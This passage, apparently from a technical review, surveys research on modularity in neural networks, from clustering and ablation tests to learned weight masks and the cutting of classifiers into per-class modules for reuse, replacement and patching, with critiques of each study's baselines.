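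Lange and colleagues expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than any other kind of regularisation they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, probably so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off. They suggest that this duplication may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut. If so, the strongest results in Filan and colleagues' experiments may reflect redundancy more than a division of labour.

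### Neurons that matter together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied clustering to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. They join two neurons if both often matter to the model's prediction on the same prompts. For each of ten million prompts, they score every neuron at the last token by

|h · ∂log p/∂h|,

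where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's top answer. The activation depends on the input and the gradient depends on what later layers do with it, so the score combines upstream and downstream information. They keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and count how often each pair appears together.

Raw counts would favour neurons that matter on almost every prompt, so each edge measures how far a pair's count exceeds the count expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. This is similar to using a shuffled baseline, but it applies to each edge instead of the finished clusters. The researchers run the Leiden community-detection algorithm at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pool the groups of up to 128 neurons.

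On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group could account for what the MLP neurons in one or more layers contributed to the prediction. A group passed this test if removing it changed the prediction substantially and removing the other neurons in those layers, except a few that are important on most prompts, left the prediction nearly intact. Random groups passed on 3% of prompts. Pooling the settings helped a lot, since no single setting covered more than 5.7% of prompts.

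The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed the right groups. It looks only at the last token, so it can't find a group that works across several positions. At each setting, Leiden also assigns every neuron to exactly one group. Spectral clustering and Lange and colleagues' method have the same restriction. The superposition hypothesis predicts that neurons can take part in several mechanisms, and a neuron that does has no single correct group. Pooling six settings allows some overlap between groups, and Shilov and colleagues suggest allowing it within each setting as well.

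## Testing whether modules do separate jobs

A low n-cut means that most connection weight stays inside the clusters, but the clusters may still not do separate jobs. The earlier two-column network has weights of 1 within a column, weights of 0.1 across columns and an n-cut of 0.18. If its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100, the hidden neuron h₁ receives 1 from its own column and 10 from the other, so the first column mostly processes the second column's input. If x₁ and x₂ always carry the same number, both columns do the same job. The n-cut is 0.18 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the inputs. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) makes the related point that modules can work separately only if paths of several steps also stay within their boundaries.

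### Ablating clusters and random groups

Hod and colleagues switched off one cluster at a time in image classifiers and compared the effect with that of switching off each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They called a cluster important if switching it off reduced accuracy more than switching off the random groups did. To see whether a cluster served particular classes, they subtracted the smallest drop in accuracy for any class from the largest.

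They summarised the results in two ways. A rank score shows whether unusually many clusters did more damage than their random groups, with 0.98 expected by chance. An average score uses 2x/(x + μ) for each cluster, where x is its damage and μ is the mean damage from its random groups. This equals 1 if the two are the same, 1.2 if the cluster does 50% more damage, and 0.67 if it does half as much. These are the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network:

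| Network | Rank score for damage | Average score for damage | Average score for range across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Every network had more highly important clusters than chance would explain, but in three of the five networks the average cluster mattered less than a random group. There was little sign that clusters served particular classes. VGG-16 shows this most clearly, because removing its clusters did more damage than removing random groups, but the damage was more even across classes.

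Hod and colleagues also generated an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the neurons in a cluster, they probably respond to related features. Clusters usually did better than random groups, by the widest margin when they came from correlated activity in the CIFAR-10 network. Part of that advantage comes from how those clusters were chosen, since neurons that are active together are easier to excite together. For clusters found from weights, the average scores were only 0.87 to 1.10.

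A cluster can be important without having a job of its own. It might do something that every class needs, or it might contain all the copies of one neuron, so that removing it does more damage than removing a random group of the same size, which would leave some copies in place. Such duplication is one possible reason why Lange and colleagues found that dropout greatly increased modularity. Better evidence of separate jobs would be a pair of clusters where removing either one harms its own job but not the other's. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) scores candidate divisions this way, counting both the damage to a cluster's own job and the damage to other jobs.

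### Learning a weight mask for each subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with subtasks instead of clusters. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps only the weights needed for one subtask. They masked weights rather than whole neurons because two subtasks can use the same neuron through different connections.

Each weight has a learned number l and stays on with probability sigmoid(l), which starts at 0.9. During training, the mask multiplies each weight by exactly 0 or 1, so it can't rescale a weight. A penalty of α times the sum of all the l values pushes unneeded weights off. If α is too low, unneeded weights survive and the subtasks seem to share more weights than they do. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the full task, raised α until accuracy began to fall, then lowered it until the network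 kept, for example, over 95% of its original accuracy.

They looked for specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights, and for reuse, meaning that a function needed twice uses the same weights both times. In one task, a network adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, and an extra input selects the operation. In another, it computes a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The table shows accuracy after removing every weight in one subtask's mask, both for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps:

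| Task | Weights removed | Feedforward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Those for adding | Adding 13%, multiplying 69% | Adding 2%, multiplying 6% |
| Add or multiply | Those for multiplying | Adding 20%, multiplying 17% | Adding 1%, multiplying 2% |
| Two additions | Those for a + b | a + b 20%, c + d 94% | a + b 2%, c + d 100% |
| Two additions | Those for c + d | a + b 92%, c + d 21% | a + b 99%, c + d 2% |

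The networks learned the two additions separately, even though they are the same function, but entangled addition with multiplication, mostly in the input and output layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. The multiplication mask also contained 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so removing it would do more damage even if the two were separate. Removing the same number of random weights would show how much of the damage comes only from the number of weights removed.

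The masks would have revealed reuse if the network had reused its weights. When the researchers edited the input and output weights so that the hidden layers had the same inputs and outputs for both pairs, the two masks shared almost all their hidden weights.

Reuse also failed on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into actions. The researchers trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a set in which "jump" appeared only on its own. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, and accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. The network apparently had weights for particular combinations rather than one general rule for "twice".

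### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights. The mask for subtask A keeps 200 of them, the mask for subtask B keeps 300, and 120 are in both. Csordás and colleagues use two measures of overlap:

- Shared weights divided by all weights in either mask: 120/380 = 0.32.
- Shared weights divided by the size of the smaller mask: 120/200 = 0.60.

Two random masks of these sizes would share 200 × 300/1,000 = 60 weights on average, giving overlaps of about 0.14 and 0.30. The two subtasks' masks therefore share twice as many weights as chance predicts. If B's mask kept 900 weights instead, random masks would share 180 on average. The second measure would then be about 0.90, making A look like a part of B even if the overlap were due to chance.

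The same baseline helps in interpreting the overlap between circuits. In the dense vision transformer from *Sparse but Not Simpler*, 2.66% of the nodes appear in at least 90% of the class circuits. This percentage is small, but it is about 14 times what random circuits of the same sizes would share.

### Separate weights for the steps of one decision

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether networks use separate weights for two steps of a single decision. In one task, the network sees four images, each showing two shapes, and picks the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside the other and touching it.

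One study froze a trained network and learned one mask for "inside" and another for "touching". It then tested each mask on sets of images where the odd one out broke only one of the two conditions, and repeated the tests on the full network with that mask's weights removed. If the network handles the two conditions separately, the "inside" mask should work only when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition, and removing its weights should do harm only in that case.

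Lepori and colleagues tested two kinds of ResNet on three visual rules and a small BERT on two grammar tasks, which gave 16 combinations of network, task and step. The masked network did better on its own step in all 16. Removing the mask affected the two steps differently, by a statistically clear margin, in only 8. In one ResNet-50 task, for example, the weights for contact were separate, while those for counting shapes were more spread out. Pruning the ResNet-50s for this task before running the tests hardly changed the results. Pretraining made the steps more reliably separate in BERT but not in the image networks.

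In a ResNet-50 trained on "inside" and counting, the masks for the two steps overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers. Lepori and colleagues take this as further evidence of separation, but the low overlap comes mostly from the size of the masks, and the ablation results are better evidence. The "inside" masks kept about 27% of the weights and the counting masks 14–16%, so random masks of those sizes would overlap by about 0.1. The comparison used only the weights common to three runs of each mask, which lowers the chance level further.

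### Whether the masks create the division

As with other learned masks, searching for a mask that isolates a subtask can create a behaviour the model doesn't have. Lepori and colleagues ran their search on networks with random weights and still found subnetworks that did one step and not the other. Finding such subnetworks in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that it has separate modules for the two steps.

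The ablation evidence is more convincing. Removing the masks from random ResNet-50s reduced performance on both steps to chance, and removing them from random BERTs often harmed the wrong step more. However, the trained ResNet-50s did not clearly differ from random ones on the "inside" and "touching" task. Lepori and colleagues also chose each mask's settings from 24 combinations to maximise the difference after ablation. They reused those settings on the random networks without a new search, which favours the trained networks.

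The choice of subtask also matters. The "inside" mask had to accept images in which the shapes don't touch, even though the original network had learned to reject them. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, used only examples from the original training data, so each mask had to preserve something the network already did.

Even then, the masked network can behave differently from the original. With the addition mask on, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication, so the mask had removed its ability to switch between operations. Its failure to multiply therefore doesn't show that the original network adds and multiplies with separate parts.

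Csordás and colleagues checked for larger changes by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in most cases, which suggests that the masked layers still produced signals the other layers could use. The exception was a large feedforward network doing the two additions with its early layers masked. This network may contain several subnetworks that can add. When the researchers removed the weights in one addition's mask from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers complete, accuracy on both additions was still about 90%.

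### Building the modules in

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built the modules first and then tested whether each did a separate job. Their network had two modules of 100 neurons, and each module received one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd or even. Each module could recognise its own digit and needed only one bit of information from the other module.

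They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. The modularity score was

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every connection is present and approaches 0.5 as the modules separate. They measured specialisation in three ways: how well a small readout could name each digit from one module, how many of the weights in a digit's mask lay in each module, and how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

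At p = 0.1, Q is 0.41 and 9% of all connections cross between modules, but the readout and activity measures showed little specialisation until p fell below 0.01, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The mask measure began to rise earlier, at about p = 0.11. In the most clusterable digit networks of Filan and colleagues, 70% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it. The comparison is rough, because that figure comes from twelve clusters and counts weight instead of connections, but ordinary networks seem far from modular enough for structure alone to guarantee specialisation.

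Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with modules of 25 neurons. Specialisation was stronger when each module received only its own digit, and weaker when the two digits were often the same. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. Specialisation also changed during processing and dropped as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information, so a test at a single step can miss it.

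In some networks, one module made all the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a division of labour too, but they measured whether each module handled one digit, so their measures didn't detect it.

Training a network to be clusterable doesn't guarantee that its clusters do separate jobs either. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that networks trained this way used smaller, disjoint circuits for different CIFAR-10 classes. In the 2025 study, Golechha and colleagues again found smaller circuits, but the clusters were no more specialised. Circuits may shrink because fewer connections are available, even if each class doesn't move into its own cluster.

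### Why the studies disagree

Hod and colleagues found little class specialisation in a CIFAR-10 classifier, while Csordás and colleagues, using the same dataset, found weights that seemed specific to single classes. When Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a simple convolutional network and by nearly 100% for some classes in a ResNet-110. The results probably differ largely because the teams chose their groups differently. Hod and colleagues clustered neurons without using the class labels, and the weights for one class may be scattered over many clusters. Also, when a mask is trained without aeroplanes, never predicting "aeroplane" lowers the training loss, so training the mask may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

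The results on reuse and on separate steps are compatible, because a network can use different weights for different functions and still learn the same function twice. Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses the same weights when it needs one function in two places, while Lepori and colleagues tested whether it uses different weights for two different functions.

Lepori and colleagues also found separation in ordinary networks, whereas Béna and Goodman found it only with extremely few connections between modules. A weight mask can select weights from anywhere in the network, but Béna and Goodman looked only at the two modules they had built. They acknowledge they could have missed specialised structures spread across both.

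Whether a network divides into separate modules also depends on its tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites convolutional networks with no built-in modules that split into two subnetworks when trained to recognise both faces and objects. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), sparsity penalties gave each task a smaller and more selective set of parts than an L2 penalty did, but the tasks still shared some computation.

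## Cutting a classifier into one module per class

Some software-engineering researchers want to divide networks into modules whether or not the networks are already modular. A programmer can copy one function out of a program or replace a faulty one, but changing what a trained classifier recognises usually means training it again. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) proposed cutting a classifier into one module per output class. Each module takes the same input as the original and gives a yes/no answer for its class. If a digit classifier is bad at recognising 5s, its developers could replace the module for 5 with one from a better classifier. If they only need to tell 0s from 1s, they could use just those two modules.

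Unlike clustering, which finds module boundaries in the network, this procedure takes them from the list of classes. It therefore returns ten modules for any ten-class network, even one with no separate part for each class.

### From a trained network to yes/no modules

The 2020 procedure worked only on fully connected networks. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, extended it to image classifiers with convolutional layers. Software engineers call each separate job of a program a "concern", which gives the steps their names. To build a module for cats, the later version works like this:

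1. **Concern identification.** Run training images of cats through the network and drop every node whose value is never positive. A node that is positive on even one cat image stays.
2. **Tangling identification.** The remaining network tends to answer "cat" to everything, because many of the nodes that raise other classes' scores have gone. Run about as many images from the other classes, spread evenly, and restore the nodes that they activate. With 200 classes and 1,000 cat images, that means five images from each of the other 199 classes.
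3. **Modularisation.** Keep the output for "cat" and merge all the others into one "not cat" output, whose weights and bias are the averages of theirs. Then work backwards from the output, removing nodes that contribute only to "not cat". (The published pseudocode appears to test for the opposite signs from the description, so anyone reimplementing this part should check it.)

In a fully connected layer, each weight links one pair of nodes, so setting a node's weights to zero removes that node. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position in the image. A three-by-three filter on a single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels has nine weights and can produce 1,024 outputs, one per position. Setting those weights to zero would remove all 1,024. Pan and Rajan therefore keep the weights unchanged and list the positions where the filter's output is never positive. A module can then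 skip a filter in one corner of the image and use it in the centre, but it still has to store the whole filter.

A single ReLU layer with four nodes and two classes, A and B, is enough to follow the steps. These are the nodes' outputs on five inputs:

| Node | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| n3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| n4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

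The score for A is n1 + n2 − n3 − n4, and the score for B is n3 + n4. The full layer classifies all five inputs correctly.

To build the module for A, step 1 runs A1 and A2, keeps n1 and n2, and drops n3 and n4. The module now gives B1 a score of 2 for A and 0 for B, so it classifies every input as A. Step 2 runs two inputs from the other class, B1 and B2, which restore n3. B1 now scores −1 for A and 3 for B, so the module classifies it correctly. In step 3, there is only one other class, so its output becomes "not A". Working backwards removes nothing, because n3 also affects the score for A.

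The finished module has three of the four nodes, and it gets B3 wrong because n4 is missing. If B3 had been in the sample, step 2 would also have restored n4, making the module the whole layer.

### The accuracy cost of cutting and recombining

To test a set of modules, Pan and Rajan run all of them on the same input. If exactly one module outputs yes, they predict its class. If several or none do, they predict the class whose module gives the highest probability of yes.

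The 2020 study used 16 networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 nodes, trained on digits, clothing, letters and Japanese characters. Recombining the modules lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on average. This average is small partly because larger changes nearly cancelled out: accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.1 points on two of the digit networks and rose by 3.5 points on one letter network. The other 13 networks changed by less than 0.2 points.

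The convolutional version lost 1.77 points on average across nine ResNets. The table gives top-1 accuracy before and after:

| Dataset | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 87.1% → 87.0% | 85.3% → 78.6% | 86.7% → 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 46.3% → 45.6% | 44.5% → 41.2% | 45.7% → 44.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 33.2% → 32.6% | 31.8% → 31.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% |

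These figures come from the version that works backwards only as far as the last convolutional layer. Without working backwards at all, the average loss was 3.46 points. It is unclear why working backwards should improve accuracy, since it only removes nodes. It also made the Tiny ImageNet modules much more similar to the original.

A small loss is weaker evidence of modularity than it looks. Suppose the modules keep every node, so that step 3 is the only change. If the original gives class c a score of z, and its scores for all n classes add up to S, then module c's "yes" score exceeds its "no" score by

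z − (S − z)/(n − 1) = (n·z − S)/(n − 1).

S is the same for every module, so the most confident module always belongs to the class that the original network ranks first. Ten complete copies of a network would therefore recombine with no loss. Recombining also hides mistakes that individual modules make. If a ten-class network scores a cat photo 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, the dog module compares 3 with the average of the other nine scores, 0.56, and wrongly classifies the photo as a dog. The recombined model is right only because the cat module is more confident.

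### Recurrent networks

*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) adapted the procedure to networks that process a sequence one step at a time. These networks usually use functions such as tanh, which is almost never exactly zero, so few nodes are completely off. The method instead compares each node's average activation, ignoring its sign, on inputs from the class and on other inputs. It removes the nodes that most clearly respond more to the other inputs, up to a limit of 20%. Modules with more nodes removed worked badly.

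A recurrent network also reuses its weights at every step. The "rolled" version of the method keeps one set of weights and removes the same nodes at every step. The "unrolled" version copies the weights for each step and chooses which nodes to remove from each copy separately.

Imtiaz and colleagues tested 60 models on tasks that included labelling questions, tagging each word's part of speech, and translation. With a single output per input, the rolled and unrolled versions both lost less than one point of accuracy on average. With an output at every step, the rolled version lost 51 points and the unrolled one lost 1. The part-of-speech taggers did worst, losing 75 to 85 points when rolled. A tagger may need different nodes at different positions in the sentence, but the rolled version uses the same nodes at every position. Unrolling takes more storage, because a module for ten steps has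 to store ten versions of the recurrent weights.

With the better-suited version for each type of model, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points. The overlap between a module and its original averaged 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 means identical. The 20% limit on removal meant the modules had to be at least roughly 80% the same as the original, though Imtiaz and colleagues describe them as significantly different. Because so little was removed, the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the classes use separate nodes.

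### Learning a mask for each class

In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) freeze the trained network and learn a weight mask for each class. They score the weights as Ramanujan and colleagues did in random networks, often keeping the top 10%. They also train a small extra layer that turns the original network's scores for all the classes into one yes/no answer. The method works on convolutional networks without modification, but the time it takes grows with the number of classes.

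Unlike Pan and Rajan, Kingetsu and colleagues want their modules to overlap as much as possible. Their recombined network contains every weight that any of the chosen modules uses, so it is smaller if the modules share weights. To encourage sharing, they add a penalty that pulls each module's scores towards the average across all modules.

The table compares the two approaches on fully connected networks, with results averaged over four networks per dataset. Overlap is the number of weights two modules share divided by the number that are in at least one of them.

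| | Overlap, digits | Accuracy, digits | Overlap, clothing | Accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Rajan (2020) | 0.51 | 96.2% | 0.61 | 87.1% |
| Learned masks with the sharing penalty | 0.66 | 96.4% | 0.70 | 85.7% |

The penalty greatly increases overlap. In one digit network, two modules that each kept 10% of the weights together used 17.5% of them without the penalty and 12.2% with it, which corresponds to overlaps of about 0.14 and 0.64. Milder versions of the penalty left the average accuracy of single modules at about 99%. The same network can evidently yield modules that share few or most of their weights, so overlap depends heavily on the objective the researcher chooses.

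Kingetsu and colleagues also tested each module on the other modules' classes. A module for 3 scored about 45% when the task was to pick out 5s, and they conclude that each module retains only the ability to recognise its own class. But any good detector of 3s would get about this score, even if its weights contained everything needed to recognise a 5. Half of the test images were 5s, and it would wrongly reject them all. The other half were spread over the other nine digits, and it would correctly reject all of these except the 3s, which are a ninth of them. Its accuracy would therefore be half of eight ninths, or 44%.

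Learning a mask can also create a computation the original network didn't use, as described earlier. Pan and Rajan's procedure is less able to do this, because it records which nodes are active instead of searching for a combination that works.

### What a module contains

A node can be active for a class without being specific to it. In the example above, n2 has the same output on every input, yet it belongs to the modules for both A and B. In an image classifier, a node that detects edges would probably be active for every class. Concern identification also tends to include nodes that are rarely active for the class. If a node is positive on 1% of cat images, the chance that it is positive on none of the 1,000 in the sample is less than 1 in 20,000. Step 2 then adds nodes because they respond to other classes.

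By chance, two modules that each keep a share s of the weights would overlap by about s/(2 − s). In the nine networks of the 2020 study that lost no accuracy, about 34% of a module's weights were zero, so random modules of that size would overlap by about 0.49. The real ones averaged 0.56. The modules were thus slightly more alike than random selections would be. One of the variants that Pan and Rajan tried did produce modules with almost nothing in common, but whenever the overlap was below 0.15, the recombined accuracy was below 24%. (The convolutional study reports an average overlap of 0.63, but between each module and the whole model, so it isn't comparable.)

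Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that a decomposition should both preserve the original's decisions and give the classes different parts. They cut BERT-small, a language model that they had trained to sort texts into 14 topics, into modules that each kept about half of the parts they were choosing from. They then counted how often the recombined model disagreed with the original on the fifth of inputs where the original's top two scores were closest:

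| How they chose each module | Disagreement | Largest overlap between two modules |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, on single weights | 1.0% | 0.994 |
| Wanda, on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.989 |
| Learned mask, all neurons starting equal | 5.2% | 0.363 |
| Learned mask, starting from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.922 |

Wanda preserved the decisions best by giving all 14 topics almost exactly the same half of the network. This is close to the case where every module is a complete copy and recombining them has to succeed. Only the learned mask with an equal start met both of Lee and colleagues' requirements. However, its overlap of 0.363 doesn't by itself show that each topic has its own neurons, because two random halves would overlap by 0.33. Changing only the starting point raised the overlap to 0.922, which is another sign that overlap depends on the procedure.

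Lee and colleagues found no setting that met both requirements in two image classifiers, since whatever reduced disagreement increased the overlap. They infer that image models spread information about a class over many shared features, while BERT stores it in more specific places. But the method also failed on BERT when the task was sorting news into four topics, so the type of network can't fully explain the failures.

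Later methods choose the parts of the network for each class by their influence on the output instead of their activity, but the classes still share most of these parts. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) measured two such methods on VGG16, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. GradSplitter uses gradients to select convolutional filters. Its modules contained 58.7% of the network's weights on average, and two modules shared 55.3% of the network's weights, or about 94% of each module. INCITE alters neurons and measures how the outputs change. Its modules contained 52.0% of the network's weights, and two modules shared 51.0% of the network's weights. GradSplitter selects only among convolutional filters, so the fully connected layers, which hold many of VGG16's weights, probably account for much of its overlap.

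The ablation test for clusters would work here too. If the nodes found only in the cat module are removed from the full network, only accuracy on cats should fall. *Sparse but Not Simpler* restores a class's circuit to a pruned model, which gives better evidence of what the class depends on than activity does, but a class can depend on parts it shares with others.

To reduce the overlap between modules, Ngo and colleagues change how the classifier is trained. Their method, MODA, adds losses from the start of training that reward similar activations within a class, different activations between classes, and few active nodes. On CIFAR-10, its modules contained 2.7% of VGG16's weights and shared 1.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The modules still shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15% in the last three.

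## Reusing class modules and checking that they still behave

Developers can combine class modules into a new classifier, replace a faulty module with a better one for the same class, or leave out a class they no longer want, all without training a large network from scratch. The original, uncut network can already do some of this. For example, it can tell cats from trucks by comparing only its scores for those two classes. Modules therefore need a further advantage, such as taking fewer resources to run or letting developers mix classes from different networks.

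### Building a new classifier from old modules

Pan and Rajan tested reuse on pairs of classes. They picked four classes at random from each of three image datasets, which gives six pairs per dataset. For each pair, they combined the two modules and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on just those two classes. The combined modules were 6.6 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points more accurate on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. The average gain was 2.5 points.

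This gain doesn't show that cutting improved anything, because the CIFAR-10 modules came from a network trained on all ten classes, while each new network was trained on only a fifth as many images. A fairer baseline would be the uncut network, limited to the same two classes.

Modules from different datasets worked less well together. With one class from CIFAR-10 and one from CIFAR-100, the combined modules were about 12 points less accurate than a newly trained network, probably because neither module had been trained to reject the other's class. Pan and Rajan then adjusted each module using images of the other's class, which reduced the gap to 7.6 points (89.8% compared with 97.4%).

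Modules can also work well together but poorly alone. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, tested Pan and Rajan's published modules one at a time as yes/no classifiers. Recombining the modules of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-100 had lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, but individually they averaged 59.5%, compared with 72.9% for the original network. The original's score is consistent with half the test images showing the class in question, in which case guessing would get about 50%.

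### Putting scores on the same scale

Modules from different networks can produce scores in different ranges. Suppose a cat module scores its training photos of cats between 2 and 6, while a truck module from another network scores its training photos of trucks between 10 and 30. A new photo of a cat gets 5 from the cat module and 8 from the truck module. Choosing the higher score labels the photo "truck", even though 8 is lower than any score the truck module gave its training photos of trucks.

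Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, rescale a module's score s to

(s − min)/(max − min),

where min and max are its lowest and highest scores on training images of its own class. The cat module's score becomes (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75 and the truck module's becomes (8 − 10)/20 = −0.1, so the answer is now right.

Rescaling can still fail, because the range doesn't reflect how the module scores images from other classes. If the truck module gives another cat photo a score of 16, its rescaled score is 0.3. The cat module would then need a score above 3.2 to win. A single unusual training image can also stretch the range and shift every rescaled score.

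### Replacing or removing a class

Pan and Rajan also replaced modules from a weaker network, one at a time, with modules for the same classes from a stronger network. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on average, and 24 of 30 replacements did at least as well as the original set. But on CIFAR-10, the best set with a replaced module scored 80.9%, below the 85.3% that the weaker network scored before it was cut into modules.

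They then replaced a CIFAR-10 module with one from CIFAR-100. The new set of modules had the right top answer 2.5 percentage points more often than a newly trained network, but the right answer was among its top five only 92% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained network.

Their example of a faulty class comes from Google Photos, which labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan trained a network on 202 classes, including people and gorillas, and tried four changes:

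| Version | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|
| Original network | 26.6% |
| All modules, unchanged | 26.0% |
| Gorilla module from a network with more training | 27.2% |
| Gorilla module from a network trained only on people and gorillas | 25.0% |
| No gorilla module | 24.0% |
| Extra check by a pair of person and gorilla modules | 25.3% |

They conclude that replacing and reusing modules can solve the problem, but accuracy over 202 classes can't show this. Testing it requires measuring how often the network labels people as gorillas before and after each change. Removing the module guarantees that the label never appears, but the network can then no longer recognise gorillas, and it may still mislabel the same photos in another way.

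Pan and Rajan estimated that reusing modules emitted 24 times less carbon dioxide equivalent than training a new network, and that replacing modules emitted 42 times less. If training stopped as soon as it reached its best result, the factors fell to 18 and 32. These comparisons leave out the one-time emissions from cutting the original network, which were 116 pounds for CIFAR-10, 371 for CIFAR-100 and 3,800 for Tiny ImageNet. Cutting a large network therefore saves emissions only if developers reuse its modules often enough. When all the classes come from one network, developers can use that network whole, without any cutting or training.

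### Patching a weak classifier

CNNSplitter, the system from the 2022 study by Qi and colleagues, makes modules by removing whole convolutional filters. This makes them smaller to store and cheaper to run, whereas Pan and Rajan's convolutional modules keep all their filters. CNNSplitter searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, mixes pairs of them and makes random changes. It rates a set of modules by

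0.9 · accuracy + 0.1 · (1 − average overlap).

Without the second term, every module could keep every filter. On four networks, the modules kept 57% of the filters on average, needed 57% less arithmetic, and lost 2.9 points of accuracy when recombined.

CNNSplitter patches a weak classifier by running it alongside a module from a stronger network and replacing the classifier's score for one class with the module's rescaled score. In *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models*, Qi and colleagues tested this on 90 classifiers that were too simple, undertrained or overfitted. Precision (the share of images given the class's label that belong to it) rose by 12.5 points on average, and recall (the share of the class's images that the classifier finds) rose by 2.1 points. Accuracy on the other classes rose by 1.2 points. A longer successor, *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through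 Modularization and Composition* (2023), reports gains of 17.1 points in precision and 5.0 in recall.

In the 2022 results, average recall fell for both the simple and the overfitted classifiers, and the overall gain came from the undertrained ones. For many classifiers, the patch seems to work largely by making them predict the class less often. Lowering the weak classifier's own score for that class might have the same effect, so it would be a useful control.

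Ngo and colleagues tested CNNSplitter's method of combining scores in 40 new cases, and accuracy on the replaced class improved in only 16. They suggest training a small extra layer to adjust the combined scores, using the weak classifier's training data and keeping everything else frozen. This improved 38 of the 40 cases, with an average gain of 12.0 points. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the new module, since undertrained classifiers also gained 6.8 points on their other classes. Training the same layer without replacing a module would separate the two effects.

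### Extracting a whole task

A developer may need several classes at once, such as five kinds of flower. SeaM, the system from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, freezes the original network and learns a weight mask together with a new output layer for the target task. It minimises

cross-entropy on the task + α · (share of weights kept),

with α usually set to 1. The extracted networks kept about 10% of the original weights on average. They ran in 42% less time, using software that skips zeros.

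On groups of five related CIFAR-100 classes, the networks extracted by SeaM averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the original ResNet-20 and 77.2% for networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The comparison with the original is probably unfair, because its scores across SeaM's tests are consistent with a network still choosing among all 100 classes, while the extracted networks chose among only five. The gain over training from scratch is better evidence that SeaM is useful.

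Like other masks trained on labels, SeaM's mask may create a computation that the original network didn't use, but this matters little to a developer who only wants a working classifier.

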